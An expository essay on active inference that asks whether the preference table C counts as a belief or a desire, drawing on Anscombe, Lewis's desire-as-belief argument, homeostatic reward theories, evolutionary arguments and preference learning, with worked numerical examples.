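Researchers call table C a prior, a preference and sometimes a belief, so we can't tell from its name what kind of state it is. Philosophers have criteria for telling beliefs from desires in people, and these are easier to apply to a model because a programmer can change one table and see what happens to the rest.

### Direction of fit

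In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective should correct his list, whereas the man should go back to the shop. The two lists differ in whether the list or the purchase should change when they don't match, and you can't tell which from the words alone.

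John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) helped to make "direction of fit" the usual name for this difference. The philosopher Michael Smith then explained it by what beliefs and desires tend to do. Someone who believes there is butter in their bag tends to lose that belief when they look inside and see margarine, but if they also want butter, that desire tends to persist and lead them back to the shop.

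Some beliefs don't behave this way. A parent who refuses to accept proof that their child cheated still has a belief, though a badly held one. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues for defining the difference between belief and desire in normative terms, by what should happen when the state and the world don't match. The parent's state counts as a belief because it should change, even if it doesn't. What "should" means for an animal is less obvious, but Yon and colleagues give a biological version, in which an animal does better when its beliefs adjust to the world and when the world comes to match its desires.

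### What the Humean theory requires

In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), the philosopher David Lewis defends the Humean theory that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He considers an apparent counterexample in which your department has to choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good. An opponent of Hume takes the vote as proof that a belief can overcome every desire. Lewis answers that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people just as warm ones can.

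Table C contains no enthusiasm or pleasure, so it could only be a cold desire. Junker and colleagues use "desire" just as broadly, for anything from hunger to the judgement that an action is reasonable. But according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, then every action involves a desire by definition, and the Humean theory is uninformative.

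A prediction that brings about its own fulfilment isn't necessarily a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the idea that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, which would mean that people who stutter want to stutter. A common repair narrows the definition by adding belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This is still too broad. The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave the example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault. The thought makes the player serve that way, even though the player doesn't want to double fault.

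In his version of the Humean theory, Neil Sinhababu adds that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from an existing one. A person who wants to stay healthy and learns that swimming is healthy may come to want to swim, but learning this alone could not have produced the desire.

### Three tests for a state in a model

These ideas suggest three questions to ask about any part of a model:

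- Does the agent use it as the standard for choosing actions?
- Does it stay put when evidence contradicts it?
- Can it vary while the agent's beliefs stay fixed?

No single question is enough to tell whether a distribution is a belief or a desire. In many simulations the programmer fills in table B and switches off learning, so B doesn't change whatever the agent observes. B is still not a desire, because it only supplies forecasts. The question about varying comes from Lewis's view that any values can go with any degrees of belief.

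### The agent that prefers red

Junker and colleagues apply this reasoning to an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. The agent explores its surroundings, sees only blue, and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world, but it still prefers red.

Suppose the preference distribution C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. The agent starts with no idea which colour is more likely, as if it had seen each once, and then sees blue 20 times. It now expects red with probability 1/22, or about 0.05, but C still gives red 0.9 because nothing in the standard design updates it. The agent then finds a door to an unexplored place, where it expects red with probability 0.2. A second agent has had the same experiences but prefers blue.

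| | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers blue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of red if it stays | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected chance of red through the door | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Preferred probability of red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Risk of staying | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Risk of going through the door | 1.36 | 0.04 |

When both agents judge by risk alone, the one that prefers red goes through the door and the other stays. Their forecasts are identical, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from C. C therefore passes all three tests, and Junker and colleagues conclude that this design is Humean.

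An agent that uses one distribution for both its beliefs and its goals can't keep preferring red while learning to expect blue. Suppose it starts by expecting red with probability 0.9, with as much confidence as ten earlier observations would justify. After seeing blue 20 times, it expects red with probability 0.3, so its preference for red has weakened too. If its initial confidence were equal to 10,000 observations, it would still expect red with probability 0.898 after seeing blue 20 times. It would keep its goal, but it would not have learned that its world is blue.

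The result for C depends on how C is updated. If C were updated by the same rule and on the same evidence as the agent's beliefs, as it is in models that learn preferences by counting outcomes, the two would converge even if C were stored in a separate table. Junker and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to cases where C is updated independently of the agent's beliefs.

### Desires without a term for desire

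Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion differently. They concede that the mathematics of active inference has no term called "desire". But a psychological description can apply to a model whose equations don't contain the corresponding word, just as a program can play chess without a variable called "strategy". They find terms in the models of decision-making that encode both what the agent desires and how strongly. In the example above, the agent desires red, and one measure of the desire's strength is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Raising the preferred probability of red to 0.99 would increase the strength to 4.6.

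Smith and colleagues simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. In ordinary language, we would say in each case that the agent wants to leave, but the model separates the drive to obtain a reward from the drive to obtain information. We could tell the two apart by showing the agent everything outside. An agent that was only curious would then have no reason to leave, while a hungry one would still go out to eat. The equations can therefore make talk of desires more precise instead of replacing it.

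They treat models of movement differently, arguing that an active inference model of how an arm reaches for a cup needs no desires because ordinary psychology doesn't attribute desires to reflexes. Yon and colleagues suggested in 2020 that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction between belief and desire, but added that no theorist had yet made this separation. Smith and colleagues and Junker and colleagues have since done so.

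### The case for calling a preference a belief

Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston defend the opposing reading in their 2022 textbook, which Junker and colleagues quote. They write that scoring plans by expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. A preference for a course of action then becomes "simply a belief about what it expects to do, and to encounter". They admit that this is odd for anyone used to reinforcement learning, which separates value from belief.

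The passage combines a claim about plans with a claim about outcomes. The claim about plans is plausible, because the agent gives each plan a probability, which can be read as a forecast of its own behaviour. When γ, the agent's confidence in the scoring, is 1, the agent that prefers red goes through the door with probability 0.66. But the agent calculates this probability from C, so the forecast depends on the preference and can't replace it. Similarly, people who know what they want can often predict what they will do without ceasing to want it.

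If C were the agent's belief about what it will see, it would contradict the agent's other tables. C assigns red a probability of 0.9, but the other tables imply a probability of 0.15 when both plans are taken into account.

A defender could answer that C describes what the agent expects *a priori*, as the kind of creature it is, before it considers its circumstances. In this sense, a fish expects water even on the deck of a boat. Friston and co-authors used similar words when they introduced expected free energy in 2015. But an agent combines a prior belief, in the usual statistical sense, with evidence to reach a new belief, and it never does this with C. The fish on the deck has ample evidence that it is out of the water, yet its "expectation" of water is as strong as before.

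It seems natural to read the preference distribution C as a belief mainly because successful animals live in surroundings that suit them. A healthy mammal on a mild day both prefers and predicts a body temperature near 37°C, so its preference and prediction distributions look the same. They differ only when things go wrong, so that is the best time to test whether C is a belief or a desire.

### Two senses of "belief"

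The dispute persists partly because any probability distribution counts as a "belief" in the technical sense, whereas a belief in the ordinary sense should change in response to evidence. The preference distribution C is a belief in the technical sense, but that doesn't make it one in the ordinary sense.

Many distributions are not based on evidence. A grocer might plan to stock 70 per cent red apples and 30 per cent green. These shares are positive and add up to 1, so they have the mathematical form of a belief. But if a delivery is all green, the grocer complains to the supplier and keeps the plan. The plan is like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, while the stock record is like the detective's.

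### The appeal to the free-energy principle

Some active inference researchers have a more general reason for denying that goals, rewards and desires really exist. They infer this from Friston's free-energy principle, according to which any system that keeps itself intact over time "will appear to model and predict its exchange with the environment". The literature calls the resulting picture of the mind a "desert landscape". Andy Clark described it in 2013 but resisted it, although his later account of desires as predictions comes close to it.

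Under one of the two interpretations that Junker and colleagues distinguish, the principle describes a mechanism that every lasting system contains. It would then rule out desires only if no such mechanism could include them. The planner is evidence that one can, since it minimises free energy when it perceives and also has a table C that works as a desire.

Alternatively, the principle might mean only that we can describe any lasting system *as if* it minimised free energy. That description would fit rocks, drops of oil and people equally well, so we couldn't use it to determine whether people have desires. Smith and colleagues allow that some simpler systems may have partial counterparts of desires, which they call "as if" desires. Models that score plans by expected free energy don't depend on the principle, so one can accept the models and remain undecided about the principle.

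### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis attacked a different attempt to reduce desire to belief, on which wanting something is believing that it would be good. Let A be the statement that Meane gets the job, and A° the statement that Meane's getting the job would be good. V(A) is how strongly someone desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the person's degree of belief. The thesis is that every rational person satisfies

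V(A) = P(A°)

Lewis's 1988 argument against it used difficult algebra. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain the simpler version that he published in 1996:

1. If the thesis is true, it must remain true after someone learns A. The desire for A would then equal P(A° | A), the probability that the appointment would be good given that it happens.
2. Learning that A is true shouldn't change how desirable A is. This assumption is known as invariance.
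3. So P(A° | A) must equal P(A°), whatever the person's beliefs.
4. Ordinary learning can make these two probabilities differ, so the thesis is false.

For example, suppose you give Meane a 0.4 chance of getting the job, and think it 0.5 likely that the appointment would be good whether or not it happens:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
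| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 0.3 | 0 |

A reliable colleague then tells you that the last possibility is false. By Bayes' rule, you divide the other probabilities by 0.7. The probability that the appointment would be good rises from 0.5 to 0.71, but its probability given that Meane gets the job is still 0.5, and the thesis requires your desire to equal both.

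### Replies to Lewis

One reply, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), rejects invariance because it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, in which the value of a statement measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Suppose that Meane's getting the job is worth 10 points more to you than the alternative, and that news you already have is worth nothing. The news that Meane got the job is then worth 9 points if you had given it a probability of 0.1, 1 point if you had given it 0.9, and nothing if you were already certain. Rejecting invariance isn't enough to defend the simple thesis, though, because the same paper gives a separate counterexample to every version on which things are either good or not, with no degrees in between.

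In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. The colleague's message mixed the two. If you learn only that Meane got the job, and think this has no bearing on whether the appointment is good, P(A°) stays at 0.5 and the conflict never arises. But if you think the department usually chooses well, the news should make you think better of the appointment, so invariance is no longer plausible.

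In *Desire, belief and expectation*, John Broome (1991) replaces the probability of being good with expected goodness. If the appointment is equally likely to have a goodness of 0.9 or 0.2, you should desire it to degree 0.55. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this view, and that it is consistent with decision theory. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen disputes its consistency with decision theory by proving that the view and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

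Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the person's state of mind. If "good" means "approved of by me", then A° changes when my attitudes change, so it can still match my desires. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. It also does little for someone who wants to do without desires, because a belief about what I approve of presupposes that I approve of something.

Lewis left one alternative unrefuted:

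V(A) = P(G | A)

Here G is the statement that something objectively good happens, so the desire for A equals the probability of a good result if A is true. Everyone with the same beliefs would then have the same desires. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the original thesis leads to a similar formula in which G may differ from person to person. The belief that A is good is then a conditional probability that already assumes A, so learning A can't change it. This blocks Lewis's argument, but it requires a statement whose probability always equals a conditional probability. Lewis argued in 1976 that there can't be one in general, though Campbell notes that philosophers still dispute this.

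In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Wolfgang Schwarz shows that Frederic, whose only basic desire is that whatever ought to happen does happen, could satisfy the equation, but with strange results. Suppose Frederic gives two ideal worlds a probability of 0.25 each. He must be certain that the first ought to be actual, because it is ideal. But if the first is not actual, the second has a one in three chance of being actual, so he must also give a probability of one third to the claim that the first ought *not* to be actual. He therefore has to take seriously the possibility that contradictory things both ought to be the case.

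### Which forms of active inference the argument affects

Lewis's result doesn't directly apply to table C, because the planner doesn't set its preference for red equal to its degree of belief in any statement. It scores a plan partly by averaging ln C over the outcomes it predicts. This fits the description of rational action in Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), where actions "serve our values according to our credences", or degrees of belief.

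The averaging rule behind Lewis's argument does count against a cruder proposal. Yon and colleagues quote a 2015 paper by Thomas FitzGerald, Raymond Dolan and Friston that equates desired outcomes with "those that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain". If this means that the strength of a desire equals the agent's current probability for the outcome, then someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 desires rain to degree 0.7 and dry weather to degree 0.3. Under the averaging rule, the value of "rain or no rain" is the probability-weighted average of these, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But "rain or no rain" is certain, so the proposal also gives it a value of 1. The two values are equal only for someone who is never uncertain. Using log probabilities doesn't help, because the average is then negative, while the log probability of a certain outcome is zero.

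Clark's version avoids this problem because on his account the strength of a desire depends on a prediction's precision relative to others. Control as inference, which adds an artificial variable for whether each step was optimal, also avoids it, because it has the same form as the formula that Lewis did not refute, with "this step was optimal" in place of G. But the designer decides how probable optimality is in each state, and nothing the agent observes can show that the designer was wrong, so the definition of "optimal" still contains the desire.

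### Where the distinction survives

The tests give different results for different designs:

| | Sets the standard for actions | Stays put against evidence | Can vary while beliefs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table C in the standard planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table C in a planner whose forecasts lean towards its preferences | Yes | Yes | No |
| An optimistic prior, as in the 2009 car | Yes | Yes | No |

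In the standard planner, calling preferences "priors" only renames the distinction between belief and desire. The planner can also represent conflicts between desires. Junker and colleagues describe a dieter who knows that cake would satisfy one preference but chooses a plan that avoids it, whereas an agent with only optimistic priors would have to stubbornly predict that it won't eat the cake. Some old disputes also apply to the planner. If an intention is just the plan the agent selects, it seems to reduce to a combination of beliefs and desires, but many philosophers think intentions do more than that.

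The distinction is blurred but still present in the hybrid that Parr and Friston describe, where preferences influence what the agent expects. Suppose such an agent multiplied its forecast by its preferences and rescaled the result. Given the same evidence that red has a 0.2 chance, an agent that prefers red would expect red with probability 0.69, and one that prefers blue would expect red with probability 0.03. C now affects the forecast, but evidence about colours still doesn't change C, so this is closer to wishful thinking than to a merger of belief and desire.

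The 2009 design removes the distinction between belief and desire, because giving the car a new goal meant giving it new expectations about where it would end up. Philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a "besire", as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains. Merging the two does little harm in a reflex that moves an arm, because the person can still want the coffee and see the cup at other levels of the brain. It does much more harm in a whole agent, which can't fully recognise that its world is blue while still wanting red. Stampe's example of the tennis player also gives a reason to doubt that the merged state is a desire at all, because an expectation can move the body towards something the person would much rather avoid.

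## Where preferences come from: set points, evolution and learning

In the standard planner, evidence about the world doesn't change the preference distribution, C, so its contents must have another source. In a simulation, the programmer specifies them. For living things, researchers attribute them to the body's set points, evolution, or the animal's experience.

### Set points

A set point is the value a control system steers towards, like the temperature chosen on a thermostat. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, describes the set point as the mean of a prior belief about the states the body should be in, and the tolerable range as the variance of that belief. The range is very narrow for blood oxygen and wider for blood pressure.

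The width of the preference distribution determines how much a deviation matters. Suppose a bodily variable is two units from its set point. The log preference is 8 lower than at the set point if the standard deviation is half a unit, but only 0.5 lower if it is two units.

*Consciousness in active inference* adds that both the mean and the precision can change with circumstances. When an animal flees a predator, its heart rate and blood pressure rise, while its core temperature and blood acidity stay almost constant. This rise helps the animal return to its usual states later, so some set points help maintain others.

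### Reward as a fall in drive

Set points can also explain motivation without any talk of prior beliefs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as its distance from its set points:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the current level of a bodily variable, h* is its set point, and the sum runs over all such variables. The numbers n and m determine how sharply drive rises with distance from the set points. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

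Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, so that an animal with only one need has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. It eats a meal worth two units of food:

| Condition before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three units short of food | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| One unit short of food | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Three units short of food, four short of water | 18.4 | 16.0 | 2.3 |

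The same meal can be rewarding, neutral or punishing. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about overfed animals. In the last row, thirst makes food less rewarding, which matches experiments in which one unmet need weakens the appetite for things that satisfy another.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable lead to the same behaviour, provided that the animal discounts later rewards. In discrete steps, with d as the discount factor, the reason is visible in one line:

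total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − d)(D₁ + dD₂ + d²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives low. Without discounting, only the starting and final drives would affect the total reward. An animal three units short of food could eat at once, for a reward of 9, or starve until it was five units short and then eat, for rewards of −16 and then 25. Both total 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating at once is still worth 9, but starving first is worth 6.5.

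Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive (D) is the same as surprise, which makes the preferred probability of a bodily state proportional to exp(−D). An agent that maximised its discounted log preference would rank plans in the same order as one that seeks reward. Set points are therefore not evidence that goals are predictions, because a theory built on reward has them too.

### What the body detects

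An older experiment shows that distance from a set point can't fully explain wanting. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Animals that received water in the mouth for pecking the yellow key soon switched to it, and stopped when they had drunk enough. Others received the same amount directly into the stomach and never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst.

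Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that animals estimate how much an outcome will help them from its taste and feel. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated benefit of zero. The estimate can also be too high, which would explain why animals seek saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. This resembles sensor tampering, in that evolution may have "designed" an animal to keep its energy reserves up, but a sweet taste is enough to attract it.

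To model overeating, they add a bonus for very palatable food, regardless of the animal's condition. Suppose the bonus is 2 per bite and each bite adds one unit of food. If the animal is at its set point, another bite raises its drive by 1, leaving a net gain of 1. The next bite would raise its drive by 3, which is more than the bonus, so the animal stops one unit above its set point. This fits the way people eat rich desserts after a full meal, but the bonus is a preference that the set point doesn't explain.

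### From bodily needs to finishing a book

Animals can learn to respond to a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response because warming early reduces its temperature's total deviation from the set point over the following hours.

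Learning can also pass value back from food or warmth to things that lead to them, such as money. If a wage leads three steps later to a meal with a reward of 8, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, the wage is worth about 5.8. Likewise, a student might want to finish a book because it leads to a qualification, a job and eventually dinner.

But a want that depends on its consequences should fade when they stop, just as the animals stopped pecking the green key, and many people want to finish a novel that will never earn them anything. Information gain is a more promising explanation, but an incomplete one. A reader who suspects four characters equally of a murder would gain 1.39 units of information by learning which one did it. A friend could tell them in a few seconds, but most readers would be annoyed. Neither hunger nor uncertainty about the murderer explains why they want to find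 out by reading the book.

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, propose that brains evolved from simple controllers to hierarchical ones, and that one scheme covers reflexes, habits and deliberate goals. In such a hierarchy, a high-level preference for being well read could set a lower-level goal of reaching the last chapter of a book. This explains how a general want produces a specific one, but not where the preference for being well read comes from. Adding a set point for "books finished" would only restate that the person wants to finish books.

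Wants that concern other people raise the same question. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies homeostatic reward to behaviour that benefits others. If a parent's drive rose with a child's hunger, feeding the child would be rewarding even when the parent had eaten. The theory can easily describe such a parent, but why the child's hunger raises the parent's drive needs a separate explanation, and evolution is the obvious candidate.

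### The argument from evolution

The evolutionary argument starts from the near-truism that animals could enter states that would destroy them but are rarely observed there, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out. *A variational approach to niche construction* identifies an organism's phenotype, its characteristic form and behaviour, with the states it occupies most of the time. A fish, for instance, is more likely to be in water than anywhere else.

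*The hierarchically mechanistic mind* argues that natural selection shapes "adaptive priors", inherited expectations that guide an animal towards unsurprising states. An animal that acts to fulfil its expectations and expects to be where its kind is usually found will seek out those places. The literature often treats preferred states and unsurprising states as the same thing. *Resilience phenotypes derived from an active inference account of allostasis*, for example, refers to "preferred, characteristic, or unsurprising" states as if the words were interchangeable.

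Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, objects that probable states can be bad. Someone born into poverty will very probably lack basic goods, but that doesn't make the lack desirable. He points out that the argument has to assume evolution has given us the belief that bad states are improbable, supposedly because ancestors who spent a lot of time in them would have been less likely to reproduce.

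That reason supports a weaker conclusion, that selection favours foxes that are hungry less often, even if hunger remains common. Suppose half the foxes in a population are hungry on 60 per cent of days and raise one cub each, while the other half are hungry on 40 per cent of days and raise three. If we count each parent once per cub, the average fox is hungry on 45 per cent of days, down from 50. If the cubs inherit the difference, the figure will approach 40 per cent over the generations.

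Suppose foxes inherited preferences that matched how often they experience each state. If they were hungry 40% of the time and mated on one day in a hundred, hunger would have a preferred probability of 0.4 and mating 0.01. They would then prefer hunger to mating by 3.7 units of log probability, and any lineage with such preferences would soon die out.

How often something happened to a Pacific salmon's ancestors can't explain why the salmon struggles both to reach its spawning ground and to escape from a bear, though a defender might try counting whole lives instead of days. Pacific salmon spawn once and die soon afterwards. Most die too young to spawn, so spawning isn't typical of the species, but all of a salmon's ancestors spawned. They also all died, so counting lives makes death as typical of them as spawning.

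*Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* offers a more careful version, in which natural selection works like a comparison of statistical models, favouring genotypes that make adaptive states probable. This gives the right result for the salmon, but only because "adaptive" already means that a state helps an animal leave descendants. The preferences then come from how each state affects reproduction, not from how often it occurs.

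### Where something is and where it is heading

A system's usual state can differ from its goal. In a cold house, for example, the thermostat may be set to 20°C while a weak heater keeps the house at only 17°C all winter. Someone who recorded the temperature would conclude that 17°C was the characteristic state. If the owner installs a stronger heater, the temperature will rise to 20°C. Similarly, a fox that is usually hungry will eat more when food becomes plentiful.

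Some biologists think that bodies have no set points, only "settling points" where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are equivalent, because one can define a drive function with its minimum wherever the system settles. For the house, that minimum would be at 17°C with the old heater and 20°C with the new one, even though the thermostat's setting never changed. To find out what a system is steering towards, one has to observe both where it usually settles and what it does when an obstacle is removed.

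*Integrating Evolutionary, Cultural, and Computational Psychiatry* describes an innate preference for energy-rich food, paired with learned beliefs about the chance of finding any. An animal can therefore want such food strongly while correctly expecting to find little. The planner separates preferences from beliefs in the same way, with preferences in C and beliefs in its other tables.

Evolution explains why animals have preferences and why many of those preferences help them survive and reproduce, but it explains rewards equally well. Keramati and Gutkin treat set points, and the numbers n and m, as parameters that evolution sets. Gershman notes that active inference can make distinctive predictions when utilities and probabilities don't coincide, and hungry foxes are evidence against it in such cases.

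### Learning preferences by counting

Evolution can't have prepared an animal for everything it will come to want. *The phantastic organ*, a review of predictive theories of the brain, describes expected free energy as determining "the sort of creature we believe ourselves to be". Sajid and colleagues built an agent that learns what sort of creature it is by observing itself.

They used a 3×3 version of FrozenLake, in which the agent starts in one corner and can reach either a Frisbee or a hole. An episode has up to 15 time steps, and an agent that reaches the Frisbee or the hole stays there. C starts out flat. The agent keeps a count for each outcome, beginning at 1, and adds 1 whenever it observes that outcome. Its preference for an outcome is the count for that outcome divided by the total:

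C(o) = (1 + times observed) / (sum of all counts)

(The starting counts define what statisticians call a Dirichlet prior, and adding to them is an application of Bayes' rule.) Suppose an agent has met 12 obstacles, three open squares and one goal:

| | Obstacle | Open square | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Times observed | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New count | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Preferred probability | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

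With β at 1, this is equivalent to rewarding obstacles 1.9 more than the goal, so the agent will now seek obstacles. One bad episode could produce most of these observations, since an agent that crosses three open squares and falls into a hole will observe the hole for the remaining 12 steps.

Sajid and colleagues kept separate counts for each time step and ran ten simulations of each set-up. When the agent learned only its preferences, it came to seek whichever it kept encountering, the hole or the Frisbee. When it also had to learn what each square contained, it was at first drawn to every square, because each offered information, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

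Early luck has a lasting effect under this rule. Suppose an agent starts with one count each for the hole and the Frisbee, and picks between them with probabilities equal to its current preferences. After one visit to the hole, it has a two-thirds chance of choosing the hole again. Its long-run share of visits to the hole is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Sajid and colleagues accept that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable if the agent was built to solve a particular problem. They defend the rule because a suitable reward function can be hard to write, and an agent that learns its own preferences doesn't need one. They also count an agent as successful if it maintains a consistent pattern of behaviour and persists over time, and the hole-seeker does both.

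The hole-seeker would drown on a real lake, and persists only because the game puts it back at the start after each episode. Sajid and colleagues' agent also forms its preferences from what it has done and then acts on them, which is just as circular as the idea they claim to escape, that rewards reinforce the behaviour that secures rewards. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this circularity better, because a physiologist can measure an animal's temperature or blood sugar without first watching what it chooses.

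*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) extends the method to neural networks. The agent learns preferences over states or outcomes and receives no reward in training or testing. The paper assumes that an adaptive agent learns the preferences that best reflect its environment, so an agent in an environment full of holes would learn to prefer holes. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* avoids this problem by learning preferences from an expert's behaviour, but the expert must already have suitable goals.

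### The village restaurant

Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent staying in an Italian village with one restaurant. It can't read the menu, so it tries every dish once. It then orders at random and counts how often it orders each dish. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which raises that count further. Eventually it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and it eats nothing else for the rest of its life.

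The counting rule is flawed because it ignores how the food tastes. People can dislike a dish after one bite, and they don't need repeated experience to dislike pain. They also get tired of spaghetti, whereas under the counting rule every plate makes the next one more attractive.

Junker and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If the agent updates C in the same way as its beliefs, it will come to like whatever it expects. If it updates C differently, it can want one thing and expect another, but then Bayesian belief updating no longer explains everything. They favour the second option and think that learning what is valuable will require a non-Bayesian rule.

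The restaurant example may not need such a rule. Da Costa and colleagues describe a common design in which C is a fixed preference for rewarding observations, and the agent uses Bayesian counts to learn which states produce them. Suppose C favours a good taste, and the agent starts with one count for "tastes good" and one for "tastes bad" for every dish. After a good plate of spaghetti and a bad plate of tripe, it gives spaghetti a two in three chance of tasting good and tripe a one in three chance. It now prefers spaghetti after eating each dish just once. Much of what people call discovering their preferences could be this kind of learning, in which they update their beliefs about the dishes while keeping the same preference for a good taste.

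### Preferences that follow the body

A fixed preference for good taste doesn't explain why the tenth plate of spaghetti is less appealing than the first. Explaining that requires C to change with the agent's condition. Grimbly and colleagues reweighted C in their simulated animals according to each animal's estimated hunger and thirst. If either became critical, the animal also received a large penalty for empty squares and for the resource it didn't urgently need.

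In a drought, the counting rule makes a thirsty animal want water less, while the need-based rule makes it want water more, however rarely it has found any. Suppose an animal finds water on six days out of seven in a wet week and on one day out of seven in a dry one. If it starts each week with one count for "water" and one for "no water", the counting rule gives water a preferred probability of 0.78 after the wet week and 0.22 after the dry one, when the animal needs water more.

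The need-based rule also avoids the restaurant dilemma. The animal's preferences depend partly on its beliefs about its body, but two animals equally sure they were thirsty could still want water to different degrees if their rules for converting thirst into preference differed. The animals' preferences change from moment to moment, but they never learn to care about anything new because Grimbly and colleagues wrote the conversion rule themselves.

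In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues left the gradual learning of preferences in different environments to future research and suggested Dirichlet counts as one way to do it. Under this method, an outcome becomes more preferred the more often it occurs. That would explain why a person who took up chess to please a friend may go on playing after the friend has moved away. But it would also mean that people grow fond of their commute through repetition, and many don't.

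## Inferring what an agent prefers from what it does

The examples so far start with an agent's preferences and derive its behavior from them. Researchers who study people have to do the reverse and infer preferences from recorded choices. The statistical methods are standard, and the fitted models often predict choices well. But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a model can match the record perfectly and still be wrong about both.

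### Fitting a model to choices

Suppose a game has a red box, which may contain a prize, and a blue box, which is always empty. A player has 100 turns, opens one box on each turn, and picks the red one 73 times. To estimate how much the player wants the prize, a researcher would:

1. Write a model with an unknown preference. Here the unknown is the preference strength, which is the log preferred probability of a prize minus that of no prize.
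2. Calculate how probable each of the player's choices is for a given strength. If the player is sure that the red box holds the prize, the log-odds of choosing it equal the strength.
3. Add up the log probabilities of all 100 choices.
4. Repeat this for other strengths and see which makes the record most probable.

| Preference strength | Probability of choosing red | Log probability of the record |
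|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −69.3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −58.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −66.7 |

A strength of 1 makes the record about 59,000 times as probable as a strength of 0, and about 4,300 times as probable as a strength of 2. Researchers usually start with a prior distribution over the unknown number and end with a range of plausible values. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* describes software that does this for active inference models. The user chooses which parameters to estimate, gives each a prior, and supplies the observations and actions.

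The researcher then fits rival models to the same record. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost anything a little better, so the comparison has to penalise them. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the probability of the record under the best fit. Lower scores are better, and the model with a preference strength scores 121.3, compared with 138.6 for a model in which the player picks at random. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* uses this score to compare active inference with two kinds of reinforcement learning, separately for each participant. Its active inference model has adjustable weights for the different parts of expected free energy, so the fit also estimates how much each person cares about gaining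 information.

A fitted model can also estimate preferences in situations a person faced only a few times. *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion* fits an active inference agent to all of a person's decisions, then uses it to estimate how willing they were to take risks in each context. This requires assuming that people made their decisions the same way throughout the experiment.

### Measuring aversion in psychiatric patients

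Computational psychiatrists use models like these to look for differences in how people with and without mental disorders make decisions. In *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) studied 480 people who had to weigh points against unpleasant pictures and sounds.

On each of 60 trials, participants moved a figure to one of nine positions on a runway. In the conflict trials, one end offered a pleasant picture and sound with no points. The other end offered an unpleasant picture and sound, such as a violent scene or screaming, with two, four or six points, which were not worth any money. At either end, participants had a 90 per cent chance of the outcome shown there, and each step away lowered that chance by 10 percentage points.

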